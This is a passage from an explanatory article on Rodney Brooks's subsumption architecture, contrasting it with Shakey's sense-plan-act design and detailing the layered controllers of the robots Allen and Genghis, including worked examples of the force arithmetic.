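# Subsumption Architecture and Behaviour-Based Robotics: Building Robots from Simple Reactions, and What That Offers for Safe and Ethical Machines

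## Robots that plan first, and the alternative Brooks proposed

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the subsumption architecture in 1986 as a way of organising a mobile robot's control program. The program consists of layers, each of which gives the robot one more ability. The lowest layer keeps it from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and another makes it head for distant places. Each layer normally forms a complete path from sensors to motors, and all the layers run at once. No central program holds a picture of the surroundings and decides what the robot should do next.

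The subsumption architecture belongs to a broader field, behaviour-based robotics. In this field, a behaviour is a piece of control that links sensing to action and is enough by itself to make the robot do something, such as avoid obstacles or follow a wall. Engineers extend a robot's abilities by adding behaviours and arranging how they interact. The approach grew out of dissatisfaction with an older design, in which a robot built a model of the world, then worked out a plan before moving.

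### Shakey and the sense-plan-act design

In the mid-1980s most AI researchers assumed that a robot's controller should have the three parts Gat describes in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. A sensing system turns raw sonar or camera readings into a world model, meaning a stored description of the surroundings. A planner uses the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries it out. Roboticists call this design sense-plan-act. Information flows in one direction, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the modelling and planning. Gat compares carrying out a plan to running a computer program, which is easy once somebody has written it.

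The best-known example is Shakey, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range-finder on top and touch-sensitive "cat-whiskers" around its edge. It had no arm and moved boxes by pushing them. A large computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio.

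*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports, which describe the robot's world model. The model was a list of statements in predicate calculus, a formal logic in which INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) means that box 2 is in the room with the clock. The statements covered rooms, doors, wall faces, objects and the robot itself. The team needed 170 statements to describe a floor plan of seven rooms (counting the hallway) and three boxes. Some gave the positions of doors in feet, and others estimated the error in the robot's recorded position.

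A program called STRIPS did the planning. For each action the robot could perform, STRIPS had an entry with three parts: the preconditions, which must be true before the action; a delete list of statements that may no longer be true after it; and an add list of statements that it makes true. Going through a door from room X to room Y, for instance, requires that the robot is in X and next to the door, that the door joins X and Y, and that nothing blocks the door. The action deletes the robot's old position and room and adds the statement that the robot is in Y. STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. It looked for an action whose add list included the goal, took that action's unmet preconditions as new goals, and continued until it reached conditions that already held in the model. Often several actions could achieve the same goal, so the search branched.

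In one task, a person typed an instruction to block a particular door of the clock room with box 2. The box was already in that room, but the robot was two rooms away. The robot had to be in the same room as the box to block the door, so STRIPS had to plan a way there. To go through a door, the robot first had to be next to it. The resulting plan had five steps: go to the first door, go through it into the middle room, go to the second door, go through it, and push the box into place.

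All of this depended on an accurate model, and the vision programs of the time could build one only in very plain surroundings. The SRI team therefore made large boxes and wedges with flat sides and painted them a uniform red, grey or white. They avoided black, which would have given the camera more contrast, because the range-finder needed reflected light. They chose floor tiles without visible markings and removed most shadows with light walls and regularly spaced fluorescent lamps. A dark baseboard marked where the wall met the floor. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, a retrospective written partly by members of the original team, explain that the baseboard also helped the robot correct its estimate of its position, which it calculated by dead reckoning from its stepping motors and which accumulated errors as it moved. Even with these precautions, the texture of the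 tiles at steep camera angles set off false alarms in the program that checked whether a path was clear.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, groups Shakey with the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. All three used the most powerful computers their builders could get and worked in partly engineered, mostly unchanging surroundings, but they were extremely slow. Most of the computing time went into perception and model building, and rather little into planning.

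### Two faults of planning first

Gat names two difficulties with sense-plan-act. First, building the model and planning both take time, and the world may change in the meantime, leaving the plan out of date. Second, if one step has an unexpected result during execution, the later steps run in a situation they were not intended for. A robot that stops short of a doorway and then makes its planned left turn will drive into the wall. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because the researcher ends up chasing the robot to press the emergency stop button.

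Shakey's builders partly addressed the second difficulty with a program called PLANEX, which supervised the plan. After every action, it looked for the step closest to the goal from which the rest of the plan could still succeed. It could repeat an earlier step, skip steps that had become unnecessary by chance, or return the problem to STRIPS. Kuipers and colleagues regard this ability to recover as a critical part of the software. Gat's second fault therefore applies more to pure sense-plan-act than to Shakey. However, PLANEX checked its conditions against the stored model, so it could not react to a change until the model included it. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, usually only once in a run of many hours. According to Brooks, the robot would miss the event itself but might detect the difference later, if it mattered to the current step.

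In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks also argues that Shakey worked as well as it did because its planner could treat "push the box" as a command that simply succeeds. The routine that carried out the command was a tight loop of sensing and acting, so it could cope with a box that slid sideways or was not quite where the model placed it. Brooks goes too far when he adds that these routines used no explicit world model. The reports that Nilsson collected describe a pushing routine that called a path planner and wrote the box's new position back into the model. But the touch sensors and repeated corrections handled much that the planner left out, and this is the part of Shakey that Brooks's own robots resemble.

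### Dividing the controller by activity

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed a different way to divide the control problem. Earlier builders had divided it by function, with separate parts for perception, modelling, planning, carrying out tasks and driving the motors. Because each part handles one stage of everything the robot does, the robot cannot run until some version of every part exists. A change to one part must either leave its connections to neighbouring parts unchanged or be accompanied by changes to those parts.

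Brooks divided the controller by activity. If a chair is in the way, a controller divided by function has to perceive the chair, enter it in the model and plan a way round. In a controller divided by activity, the part responsible for avoiding things takes the sonar readings and turns the robot away, whatever the other parts are doing. Brooks called the successive stages levels of competence and listed eight:

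- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, moving or still.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by looking for distant places that seem reachable and heading for them.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes.
- Level 4: notice changes in the "static" environment.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and perform tasks with them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world.
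- Level 7: reason about how objects behave and adjust plans accordingly.

The builder makes a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The builder then adds each new layer on top of the last, so the robot works from the first stage onwards.

Robots had layered controllers before Brooks. Kuipers and colleagues call Shakey the first robot with one. Shakey's top program called for an action, such as going through a door, and the programs below broke it down into rolls and turns. Brooks's lower layers, in contrast, run without commands from above. The obstacle-avoiding layer works on its own and keeps working when other layers are added above it.

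Brooks built the layers from small modules. Each was a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when particular events occur. A staircase light with a push button and a two-minute timer, for example, has two states, off and on. Pressing the button turns the light on, and it turns off when the timer runs out. Pressing the button while the light is on restarts the timer without changing the state. The device can be fully described in a few lines, and it stores only its current state and the time left. Brooks's modules could also hold some data, but none that he had written by 1986 needed as many as sixteen states.

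### Four requirements

Brooks judged the design against four requirements for a robot that has to manage without people.

A robot must pursue several goals, which may conflict and vary in importance with the situation. Brooks imagines a robot inspecting a railway track. When it hears a train, getting off the rails matters more than inspecting the next few ties, and it must still keep its balance as it moves. In his design, the layers pursue their goals in parallel, and the robot doesn't have to choose a single goal in advance.

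A robot must also cope with multiple sensors, which overlap, contradict each other, and fail under conditions no one can fully specify beforehand. A sense-plan-act robot has to merge their readings into one consistent picture, while each layer in Brooks's design uses the readings it needs.

Robustness means the robot keeps behaving sensibly when a sensor fails or the surroundings change drastically, and ideally when part of its computer breaks down. Brooks relied on the lower layers for this, because their commands still reach the motors if a higher layer produces none in time.

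The last requirement is extensibility. Each added sensor or ability needs more computing power, and without it the robot's existing abilities slow down relative to the world. Brooks's solution was to give each new layer its own processor, which is practical because layers exchange few messages.

The first robot, Allen, supported some of these claims. It had levels 0 and 1 and an unfinished level 2, and it wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, although Brooks concedes that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". When people walked in front of it, it made a detour and still reached its destination, so it could pursue two goals at once. The claims about sensors and processors rested mainly on argument, because a sonar program replaced the unfinished stereo vision for level 2 and a single computer simulated all the modules.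 Brooks (1990) reports in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that a later MIT robot, Herbert, ran on 24 small processors.

### The world as its own best model

The same 1990 essay contains the slogan people most often associate with Brooks, "the world is its own best model". His reasons are that the world is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot can find out where a wall is by looking at it. In Gat's reconstruction of the argument, sense-plan-act fails when the robot's stored information no longer matches reality, and a robot that stores nothing cannot fail this way.

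Brooks gives noise as a further reason in his essay on creature architectures. To update a model built from noisy readings, a program has to match it against new readings that are also noisy. If the robot has moved in between, it is also uncertain how the two sets of readings line up. A robot that follows a wall by keeping three sonar readings within a certain range avoids this problem because it never has to work out where the wall is in the room.

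The weak point is the sensors. A sonar pulse that strikes a smooth wall at a slant can bounce away without returning an echo, so the robot doesn't detect the wall. Gat observes that a robot might do well to remember that a wall was there a moment ago. Brooks specifies that one must sense the world "appropriately and often enough", but more readings help little if they all miss the wall for the same reason. Allen also used a limited model, since its lowest layer turned each set of sonar readings into a small map of the obstacles around the robot. The slogan is best read as advice against relying on stored descriptions that can go out of date. Researchers long disputed how much a robot could usefully store.

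Machines without a world model had existed for decades. Around 1950 W. Grey Walter, an English neurophysiologist, built small wheeled robots that became known as tortoises, and a pair went on show at the Festival of Britain in 1951. A few vacuum tubes connected a light sensor and a touch contact to the motors. The tortoises steered towards moderate light, turned away from strong light, and worked their way around obstacles. Observers found this surprisingly lifelike. The tortoises lacked a method for adding abilities without redesigning the circuit, and Brooks's layers were an attempt to provide one.

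### Two common misreadings

Brooks's 1986 proposal included maps and plans, although many accounts have him rejecting them from the beginning. Levels 3, 6 and 7 involve map building or planning, and he described map making as "of crucial importance" for a robot that is to do useful work among people. He also allowed that a single layer might need the traditional division internally to some extent. Gat notes the irony that the famous break with sense-plan-act was presented, on its face, as an extension of it. The misreading is understandable, because the layers Brooks actually built contained nothing like the logical plans of STRIPS, and his position hardened afterwards. By 1990 he was writing that the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely", and in 1991 he dismissed designs that put a reasoning system on top of a reactive one as merely postponing the reasoner's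 limitations.

Behaviour-based robotics is broader than subsumption. Several groups were moving in this direction from about 1984, and Brooks credits two besides his own. Philip Agre and David Chapman stressed that most of what people do all day is routine and involves little problem-solving. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling showed that a designer can reason formally about a robot's beliefs and goals and then compile the result into simple circuits, so that the finished robot manipulates no symbols. The work had no agreed name. Some called it "reactive planning", which Brooks considered an oxymoron.

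Subsumption's distinctive way of combining modules is to let a module in one layer override the messages passing between modules in another. Even some closely related robots did not do this. Tooth, a 1989 robot about 30 centimetres long, collected styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. It had layers much like Brooks's, but Gat, who worked on it, explains that the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice and left them to produce the commands.

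## How to build a controller in layers

To build a subsumption controller, the designer first lists what the robot should be able to do, ordered so that each ability builds on the ones before it, as in Brooks's eight levels of competence. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* defines a level of competence as an informal specification of how the robot should behave in every environment it will encounter. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Level 0 requires the robot to avoid hitting things, so a robot standing still in an empty room meets it. Level 1 adds wandering. Level 3 adds map-building, so a robot that builds a good map but drives into furniture has not reached it.

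A level describes conduct, and a layer is the group of modules that produces it. The procedure for building the layers is short:

1. Write down the levels of competence in order.
2. Build a complete controller for level 0, from sensors to motors, and run it on the robot.
3. Debug it thoroughly, then leave it unaltered.
4. Build the modules for the next level. Connect them so that they can read messages inside the existing layer and, where necessary, replace some of those messages with their own.
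5. Debug the enlarged controller, leave it alone as well, and repeat from step 4.

Freezing the finished layers makes faults easier to find. If the robot starts to misbehave after an addition, the cause is probably in the new modules or their connections to the old ones.

Brooks issued an earlier version of *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* as a laboratory memo in September 1985, with the complete code in an appendix. The code for all the layers was in one file, and each module and wire was tagged with its layer. A global setting determined which layers the computer loaded, so Brooks could run level 0 alone, or levels 0 and 1 together, without editing the modules or wires.

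Brooks did not strictly follow his rule that finished layers be left unaltered. In the memo, a single level 0 module called Motor drove the robot. By the 1986 article he had split it into two, Turn and Forward. Motor also had an output reporting whether the robot was moving, which nothing in level 0 used. Brooks had included it for level 2 and admitted to being "not completely happy" about it. A designer who intends to leave a layer unaltered has to guess what later layers will need to read from it. Nothing in the architecture helps with this, and Gat objects that layering is only a recommendation in subsumption, with no mechanism to enforce or support it.

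### Testing in ordinary rooms

Brooks wanted every layer to cope with ordinary rooms from the start. Shakey's builders, by contrast, had painted their boxes and chosen their floor tiles to suit the robot's vision programs. Brooks thought it was a mistake to build a special world in which a robot's models can be exact, and he made it a principle to provide no artificial environment. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he adds that the form of the lowest-level connections to sensors and motors affects the whole system. If the obstacle-avoiding layer works only with clean sonar echoes, every later layer inherits that weakness, and the rule against altering finished layers makes the weakness awkward to fix.

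For the same reason, he left out a separate step for calibrating the sensors. Each layer had to work with sonar readings that were only roughly right.

The robot and its communication links were not ready when Brooks wrote the memo, so he tested levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2 only in simulation. He included the robot's faults in the simulator. Turns and forward movements were off by up to 5 per cent. Sonar pulses could bounce off several walls or fail to return in time, and the readings contained noise to represent the effects of heat and humidity. Anything less realistic, he wrote, "leads to incorrect control algorithms". A program that relies on the robot moving exactly as commanded would pass a test in an error-free simulation and then fail in a real corridor.

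### Inside one module

Brooks later called his modules augmented finite-state machines. Each has named states, registers that hold data, timers, and wires that carry messages in and out. "Augmented" refers to the registers and timers, which an ordinary finite-state machine lacks.

Each state is one of four kinds. An event dispatch waits until particular messages arrive or a delay runs out, then moves to the state listed for that event. A side effect calculates a value and stores it in the module. A conditional dispatch tests a condition and chooses between two next states. An output state calculates a message and sends it along an output wire.

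The 1986 article includes the code for one module, Avoid, which has one state of each kind. Avoid belongs to level 1 and steers a wandering robot around obstacles. Its two inputs are force and heading. Force is the combined push of all the obstacles the sonars have detected, as if each one repelled the robot. Heading is the direction the robot would travel if nothing were in the way. Avoid has one output, command, and one variable, which stores the result of its calculation.

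| State | Kind | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIL | Event dispatch | Waits until a new force and a new heading have both arrived | PLAN |
| PLAN | Side effect | Adds the force and the heading together and stores the sum | GO |
| GO | Conditional dispatch | Compares the size of the sum with a threshold of 1.0 | START if the sum is larger, otherwise NIL |
| START | Output | Converts the sum into a movement command and sends it | NIL |

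The threshold in the GO state filters out movements that would take less than a second. According to the 1985 memo, the weak push of distant obstacles would otherwise make the robot "buzz", turning a long way and then moving forward only slightly.

The Avoid module keeps the sum from its last calculation until the next one overwrites it. It does not store the positions of the obstacles. Its complete description takes about a dozen lines of code.

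Those lines leave out some of the work. Avoid calls separate Lisp functions to add forces that point in different directions and convert the result into motor speeds, which takes more computing than moving between four states. Brooks acknowledged the problem in the memo, because his plan for extending a robot depended on cheap processors. He estimated that a ring of about 60 processors, each handling one bit at a time, could do the spatial arithmetic for any one module. Two later robots made from toy cars, Tom and Jerry, needed much less computing. Their sensors and data paths were one bit wide, and their three-layer controller fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

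Programmers eventually stopped writing out the states by hand and wrote rules instead, using a language that Brooks (1990) describes in *The Behavior Language; User's Guide*. Each rule has a condition and some actions to perform whenever the condition becomes true, and a compiler turns each rule into one augmented finite-state machine. The programmer groups rules into behaviours. Rules in the same behaviour can share registers, but separate behaviours share no data structures and communicate by sending messages.

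### Messages that can disappear

In the 1986 design, each input wire ends in a buffer with room for one message. A new message replaces the old one, read or unread. The receiving module sends no acknowledgement, and the sender cannot check whether a message arrived. Brooks writes that messages are lost "quite often". The modules share no memory, so a value that one module calculates can reach another only along a wire.

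Losing old messages is mostly an advantage for sensor readings. In the 1985 code, the sonar module produced a new map of obstacles about once a second, and the wandering module produced a new heading every ten seconds. The Avoid module needed both a force message and a heading before it could calculate anything. About ten force messages arrived for each heading, and all but the last were lost. That last message was at most about a second old. If the wire had queued the messages, Avoid would have processed them in order and steered around places where obstacles had been some time earlier.

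A lost command is more serious, because nothing replaces it unless the sender repeats it. Turn, the module that starts the robot's movements, ignores every message that arrives while the robot is moving, so a module that sends its command only once during that time has no effect on the robot.

Every module also has a reset input. A message on this input returns the module to its NIL state, whatever it was doing. In Allen's controller, modules reset only other modules in their own layer, for example to make one ready for the next movement.

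### Suppression, inhibition and defaulting

A higher layer influences a lower one through extra wires that join the existing ones. In suppression, the new wire joins an input of the lower module. A message on the new wire enters the module as if it had come from the usual source, and blocks messages from that source for a set time. In inhibition, the new wire joins an output. A message on it blocks that output for a set time without replacing it, and the blocked messages are lost. Neither method changes the program inside the lower module.

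*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) adds a third method called defaulting. It works like suppression with the priorities reversed. Messages from the original wire block those from the new one, so the new wire controls the input only while the original wire carries no messages.

Suppose one module sends speeds to the wheels and a designer adds another that sends a speed of zero. If the new module suppresses the old one, the wheels receive zero and stop. If the new module inhibits the old one, the wheels receive no new speed and may keep turning at the last one. With defaulting, the wheels receive zero only when the old module has nothing to send. A designer who wants the robot to stop therefore has to send a command to stop, since cutting off the other commands may not be enough.

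These connections are how subsumption settles conflicts between layers, although other behaviour-based controllers use voting or blend the commands.

### From long periods to a steady stream of messages

In the 1986 article, the designer chose the duration of each suppression or inhibition separately. For example, a single message on the wire from Avoid to Turn blocked Turn's usual input for 20 seconds. In the 1985 memo, the corresponding period was 1.5 seconds. To choose such a number, the designer guesses how long the robot will take to carry out the command.

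*A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes a fault in this scheme that Connell found while programming the arm of the MIT robot Herbert. A higher module might send one command and take over a wire for 20 seconds, but the robot finishes the movement in three. Two seconds later, a lower module sends a command. The robot is free to carry it out, but the wire is still blocked, so the command is lost. When the wire opens 15 seconds later, the robot stays idle because the lower module has already sent its only message.

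Connell solved this by making modules repeat their commands continuously. A higher module controls a wire only while it keeps sending, a principle he calls "use it or lose it". The lower module also repeats its command, so the command gets through as soon as the wire is free. Repetition also lets a module correct its instructions while the robot is carrying them out.

Some actions still need to continue for a while after their trigger has gone. For instance, a hand reaching for an object should not stop the moment its sensor no longer detects the object. Connell moved this kind of timing from the wires into the modules, using a device called a monostable. It keeps a condition true for a fixed period after a triggering event, and a new event restarts the period. The staircase light in the previous section works the same way.

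Brooks adopted the change and fixed the timing for the whole system. On the walking robot he describes in 1989, each module's clock ticks about every 0.04 seconds, and both suppression and inhibition last for two ticks. A module can send at most one message per tick, so one that sends at full speed keeps control without a break. If it fails or has nothing more to send, the lower layer regains control of the wire in less than a tenth of a second. The clocks are not synchronized, which is probably why Brooks allowed two ticks instead of one. Brooks's guide to the Behavior Language gives the same period for defaulting.

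This requires many more messages. A wire that once carried one message in 20 seconds now carries up to 25 a second. Herbert could not have supported this, because the links between its processors carried at most ten packets a second. At that rate, a two-tick suppression would lapse before the next message arrived.

### Allen's lowest layer

Allen was about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres tall. Its three wheels steered together, so it could turn almost on the spot. It had a ring of twelve sonars, and two cameras on a tilting head. A small onboard processor relayed sensor readings and motor commands, while a Lisp machine (a type of computer then used in AI laboratories) ran all the modules from elsewhere in the room. The 1986 article describes a radio link between the two, but a cable had replaced it by the time of *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987).

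Level 0 consists of six modules:

- Sonar discards invalid readings and produces a map that gives the direction and distance of each obstacle from the robot. It sends the map to Feelforce and Collide.
- Feelforce treats each obstacle on the map as the source of a repulsive force, adds all the forces together, and sends the total to Runaway.
- Runaway checks whether the total is large enough to matter. If it is, Runaway sends Turn a heading that leads away from the obstacles.
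- Turn rotates the robot to the new heading and passes the command on to Forward. It then ignores further commands until the movement is over.
- Forward drives the robot the required distance, unless a message arrives on its halt input. When the robot comes to rest, Forward reports how far the wheels have turned, and this report resets Turn.
- Collide looks for obstacles directly ahead on the map and sends a halt message to Forward if it finds one.

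Sonar readings reach the motors by two routes. One, through Feelforce and Runaway, moves the robot away from anything that comes close. The other, through Collide, halts the robot if it is about to drive into a wall while escaping. A robot caught between a person and a wall may need several short movements to get away, because each one can end in a halt.

A halt message stops the robot only when it is moving forward, and has no effect while it is turning or stationary. Stopping also does not protect the robot from something that drives into it, so the halt alone guarantees little about safety.

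Brooks found that the two routes together worked with roughly calibrated sonars and with many different formulas for the repulsive force. In his 1985 version, the force fell with the fifth power of distance, because he wanted obstacles to push hard at close range and hardly at all beyond the distance at which the robot needed to manoeuvre. In the 1986 version, it fell with the square of distance. Halving the distance to an obstacle makes its push 32 times as strong under the 1985 formula and four times as strong under the 1986 one.

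### Adding wandering

Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid (described above). Wander produces a random heading about every ten seconds and sends it to Avoid. Avoid also receives the total force from Feelforce, through an extra branch on an existing wire. It combines the heading with the force and sends the result to Turn, where it suppresses the commands from Runaway.

All six modules of level 0 continue to run. Feelforce still calculates the same total, and because Avoid includes it in its sum, obstacles still push the robot off its course. Collide can still halt the robot directly. Only Runaway's messages fail to reach the motors, and only while the suppression lasts. In the 1990 essay, Brooks describes the avoidance behaviour as "subsumed" by the new layer, meaning that the new layer has taken over its job and included its result. The architecture takes its name from this relationship.

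If Wander stops working, Avoid receives no headings and sends no commands. The suppression then expires, Runaway's messages reach Turn again, and the robot returns to its level 0 behaviour. No module has to detect the failure or switch the robot to a different mode.

### Adding exploration

Level 2 makes the robot choose a distant place and travel to it. Its first module, Status, monitors Turn and Forward and reports whether the robot is busy. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module starts looking for a destination. Whenlook also inhibits Wander, so the robot stays still during the search, and resets the modules that tracked the last journey.

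Another module, Look, then starts a search for a corridor of free space. The sonar program does this search in place of the unfinished stereo vision. Look rejects poor candidates and passes an acceptable one to Pathplan as an angle and a distance.

Pathplan sends a heading to Avoid rather than to the motors, and this heading suppresses the random ones from Wander. Avoid bends it away from obstacles like any other heading, so the robot often doesn't go where Pathplan directed it. A module called Integrate therefore adds up the robot's movements since the search. Pathplan compares the total with its goal and sends new headings until the two are close enough.

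This arrangement lets Pathplan be quite simple. It needs no information about chairs or people, because it corrects for their effects afterwards. But it relies on the wheels to measure distance, so if they slip, it may register an arrival while the robot is still some way off.

Adding a higher layer can stop lower layers from working, depending on which wires the designer chooses to block. The 1985 version of level 2 had a module called Grabber, which took control of the robot before each journey. It halted the robot and inhibited Wander, Avoid and Runaway, so for two seconds the robot could not move away from an approaching object. Another module, Straighten, blocked halt messages for 2.5 seconds while it turned the robot to its final orientation. Brooks reasoned that a robot turning on the spot cannot run into anything. The 1986 article describes neither module, and its level 2 leaves both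 avoidance routes working.

### The forces in numbers

An invented example shows the arithmetic inside Feelforce and Avoid. In it, an obstacle *d* metres away repels the robot with a force of 1/*d*², in arbitrary units. Each obstacle counts as a single point, although a real wall would return several sonar echoes. The example uses Avoid's threshold of 1.0 and a threshold of 3.0 for Runaway, which comes from the 1985 code.

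One obstacle is 0.5 metres ahead of the robot and another is 1 metre to its left. The obstacle ahead pushes the robot backwards with a force of 1/0.5² = 4, and the one on the left pushes it to the right with a force of 1/1² = 1. The combined force is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1, and points backwards and slightly to the right. This is above the threshold of 3.0, so with level 0 alone Runaway sends a command and the robot moves away in that direction.

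If we now add level 1 and Wander pulls the robot forwards with a force of 5, Avoid adds this pull to the same total from Feelforce. Subtracting the backward push of 4 leaves a force of 1 forwards, alongside the push of 1 to the right. The combined force points 45 degrees to the right and has a size of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. This is above Avoid's threshold of 1.0, so Avoid sends its command and suppresses the one from Runaway. The robot heads diagonally past the obstacle in front and away from the one on its left.

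Once the robot is within 1/√5 metres (about 0.45 metres) of an obstacle straight ahead, the obstacle pushes back harder than a pull of 5. If the controller used the fifth-power formula of 1985 instead, the obstacle at 0.5 metres would push back with a force of 32, so the same wandering pull would not take the robot past it.

Adding forces in this way finds a route with very little computation. According to Brooks, the sum always points along the path of least energy that the roboticist Oussama Khatib had calculated in 1983 for robot arms. But Avoid considers only the forces at the robot's present position, so the robot can get stuck.

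### A wall in front of the goal

Suppose next that the only obstacle is a wall 0.5 metres ahead, and that a faulty sonar reading has made Pathplan choose a goal behind it. The goal pulls the robot forwards with a force of 4.5 and the wall pushes it back with a force of 4. The sum is 0.5 forwards, which is below Avoid's threshold, so Avoid sends no command and the robot stops. It might be able to reach the goal through a door two metres away, but neither force points towards the door.

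Brooks observed this on the real robot. Whenlook gets the robot out of the situation by detecting that the robot has been idle for a few seconds and starting a new search for a corridor, as it would after a successful journey. Avoid and Pathplan do not free the robot. In the 1985 code, Pathplan sends a new heading only after it receives a report of a movement, and a robot that is standing still produces no reports. The recovery is simple because no module has to work out that a wall is in the way, but if the sonars give the same wrong reading again, the robot may choose the same goal.

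The wall pushes with a force of 4, which is above Runaway's threshold of 3.0, so Runaway keeps sending commands to retreat. The robot stands still only because Avoid's last command, sent as the robot approached the wall, is still suppressing them. A suppression time of 20 seconds is long enough for Whenlook to act.

If the suppression lasts 1.5 seconds, as in the 1985 memo, the same numbers produce a different result. Runaway's command soon gets through and the robot backs away. Beyond about 0.58 metres, the push of the wall drops below 3.0 and Runaway stops sending commands. Meanwhile, the movement has produced a report, so Pathplan sends a new heading. The pull of the goal is now clearly stronger than the push of the wall, and Avoid sends the robot forwards again. The robot could go back and forth like this indefinitely, never idle for long enough to trigger Whenlook. A designer could inspect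 every module without finding the cause, because the cause is how long one suppression lasts on a wire between two layers.

### What happened when Brooks ran it

In the simulator, the robot wandered through a set of rooms under levels 0 and 1 without hitting anything. For level 2, Brooks gave it two exact corridors to follow, with a square obstacle in the way. It went around the obstacle, finished close to both goals, and then returned to wandering.

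On the physical robot, Brooks added the layers one at a time. With only level 0, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. With level 1 added, it set off in a random direction after a few seconds of standing still. It tended to go slightly too far and end up close enough to an obstacle for Runaway to react. Brooks blamed the uncalibrated sonars and the force formula, and suggested that the robot might learn from such mistakes to adjust its own settings.

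The 20-second suppression in the article is hard to reconcile with Runaway's reactions. While the robot wanders, Avoid sends a new command roughly every ten seconds, so it would renew the suppression before it ran out, and Runaway's commands would almost never reach the motors. The published 20 seconds may have been only an illustration of the notation, and the robot itself may have used a shorter period.

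Under level 2, the sonar program usually picked the most distant point in the room. The robot could reach its goal even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

Allen ran for a few hours without a collision, but only among slow-moving obstacles, and Brooks accepted that a fast-moving object or a very cluttered room might cause one. He did not report speeds, the number of runs or near misses, and he did not compare Allen with a robot that planned first. The trials are good evidence that the three layers could run together on a real machine and that each added the ability Brooks intended. They give little indication of how fast an object could approach before Allen failed to avoid it.

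Flynn and Brooks add that they could easily substitute other behaviours in Allen's controller, such as finding doors. But the group paused work on Allen's higher layers to build robots that carried their controllers on board, because the finite-state machines had turned out to be so simple that running them on a Lisp machine seemed excessive.

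## How walking and can collecting arise from simple parts

In Allen's controller, it is fairly easy to tell which module is responsible for which movement. This is harder in later robots from the same MIT group. Genghis, the six-legged robot that Brooks described in 1989, walked although none of its modules contained an instruction to move the body forwards. Herbert could find a soda can and pick it up although the part that found the can sent no message to the part that picked it up. Roboticists call this emergent behaviour. It arises from the modules interacting with each other and with the world, and is not specified in any single module. Such behaviour can still be explained, and for Genghis the explanation is short enough to give almost in full.

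### Standing and stepping

Genghis was about 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. Each of its six rigid legs had two small motors at the shoulder, one to swing the leg forwards and backwards and the other to raise and lower it.

Brooks began with twelve modules, two per leg, each controlling one motor. Each module only stores a target position, sends it to the motor, and reports the latest target on an output wire. The initial targets are those of a standing robot, so Genghis stands up when switched on.

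Stepping takes four more kinds of module. "Alpha" is Brooks's name for the motor that swings a leg forwards and backwards.

- Leg down (one per leg) lowers its leg whenever the leg is raised.
- Alpha balance (one for the whole robot) adds up the swing of all six legs, counting a leg that points straight out as zero, a forward swing as positive and a backward swing as negative. If the sum is positive, it sends every leg the same message to move back slightly. If the sum is negative, the message is to move forwards slightly.
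- Alpha advance (one per leg) swings its leg forwards whenever the leg is raised, and suppresses the messages from Alpha balance to that leg.
- Up-leg trigger (one per leg) waits for a trigger message. If one arrives while the leg is down, it suppresses Leg down and raises the leg.

When a trigger reaches one leg, the leg rises, and because it is raised, Alpha advance swings it forwards. The sum of the swings is now positive, so Alpha balance sends the legs a message to move back. This has no effect on the raised leg, but the other five are on the ground, so they push the body forwards as they move back. Leg down then lowers the raised leg, which lands further forward than it started.

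Suppose the raised leg swings forwards by 20 units. The other five must then each move back by 4 units to bring the sum back to zero. After all six legs have had a turn, each has swung forwards 20 units once and moved back 4 units five times, so the legs are back at their original angles. The body has advanced by 24 units, although no module calculates that distance.

With these modules the robot can "very nearly walk", as Brooks puts it, but nothing triggers the legs. The last module, Walk, triggers them in a fixed pattern. Brooks wrote two versions, each with a 2.4-second cycle. One produces the alternating tripod, a common insect gait, by triggering three legs at once every 1.2 seconds while the other three support the body. The other produces a ripple from back to front by triggering a different leg every 0.4 seconds. Brooks only had to replace this module to change the gait. In the invented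 example, the tripod would advance the body by 40 units per cycle instead of 24, because each time three legs swing forwards by 20 units, the other three must each move back by 20.

### Two modules that coordinate all the legs

The walking controller has 32 modules. Thirty of them form six identical sets of five, each dealing only with its own leg. The other two, Alpha balance and Walk, provide all the coordination between legs. Brooks's conclusion that walking needs "very limited central coordination" fits this design better than the description of the networks as "completely decentralized" in the summary at the head of his article, which goes too far.

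Walk explicitly contains the order in which the legs rise, so that order is not emergent. Without Walk, no leg would receive a trigger and the robot would stand still. The body's forward movement does emerge, from Alpha balance, the rule that a raised leg swings forwards, and the grip of the other feet on the floor. On a perfectly slippery floor, the same modules would move the legs in the same way, but the robot would not move forwards.

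This version of Genghis also uses no sensors. The modules respond to the motor targets that other modules set, and nothing measures where the legs are. If someone lifted a leg by hand, Alpha advance would presumably not swing it forwards. Genghis could respond to its surroundings only after Brooks had added further modules, although he calls these earlier reactions "reflexes", a word that suggests a response to something outside the robot.

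### From 32 modules to 57

The simple walker could cross uneven ground, but it pitched and rolled heavily. Brooks improved it in stages without changing the existing modules.

| Ability | Modules added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | 12 |
| Simple walking | 20 | 32 |
| Yielding when the load on a leg is too high | 12 | 44 |
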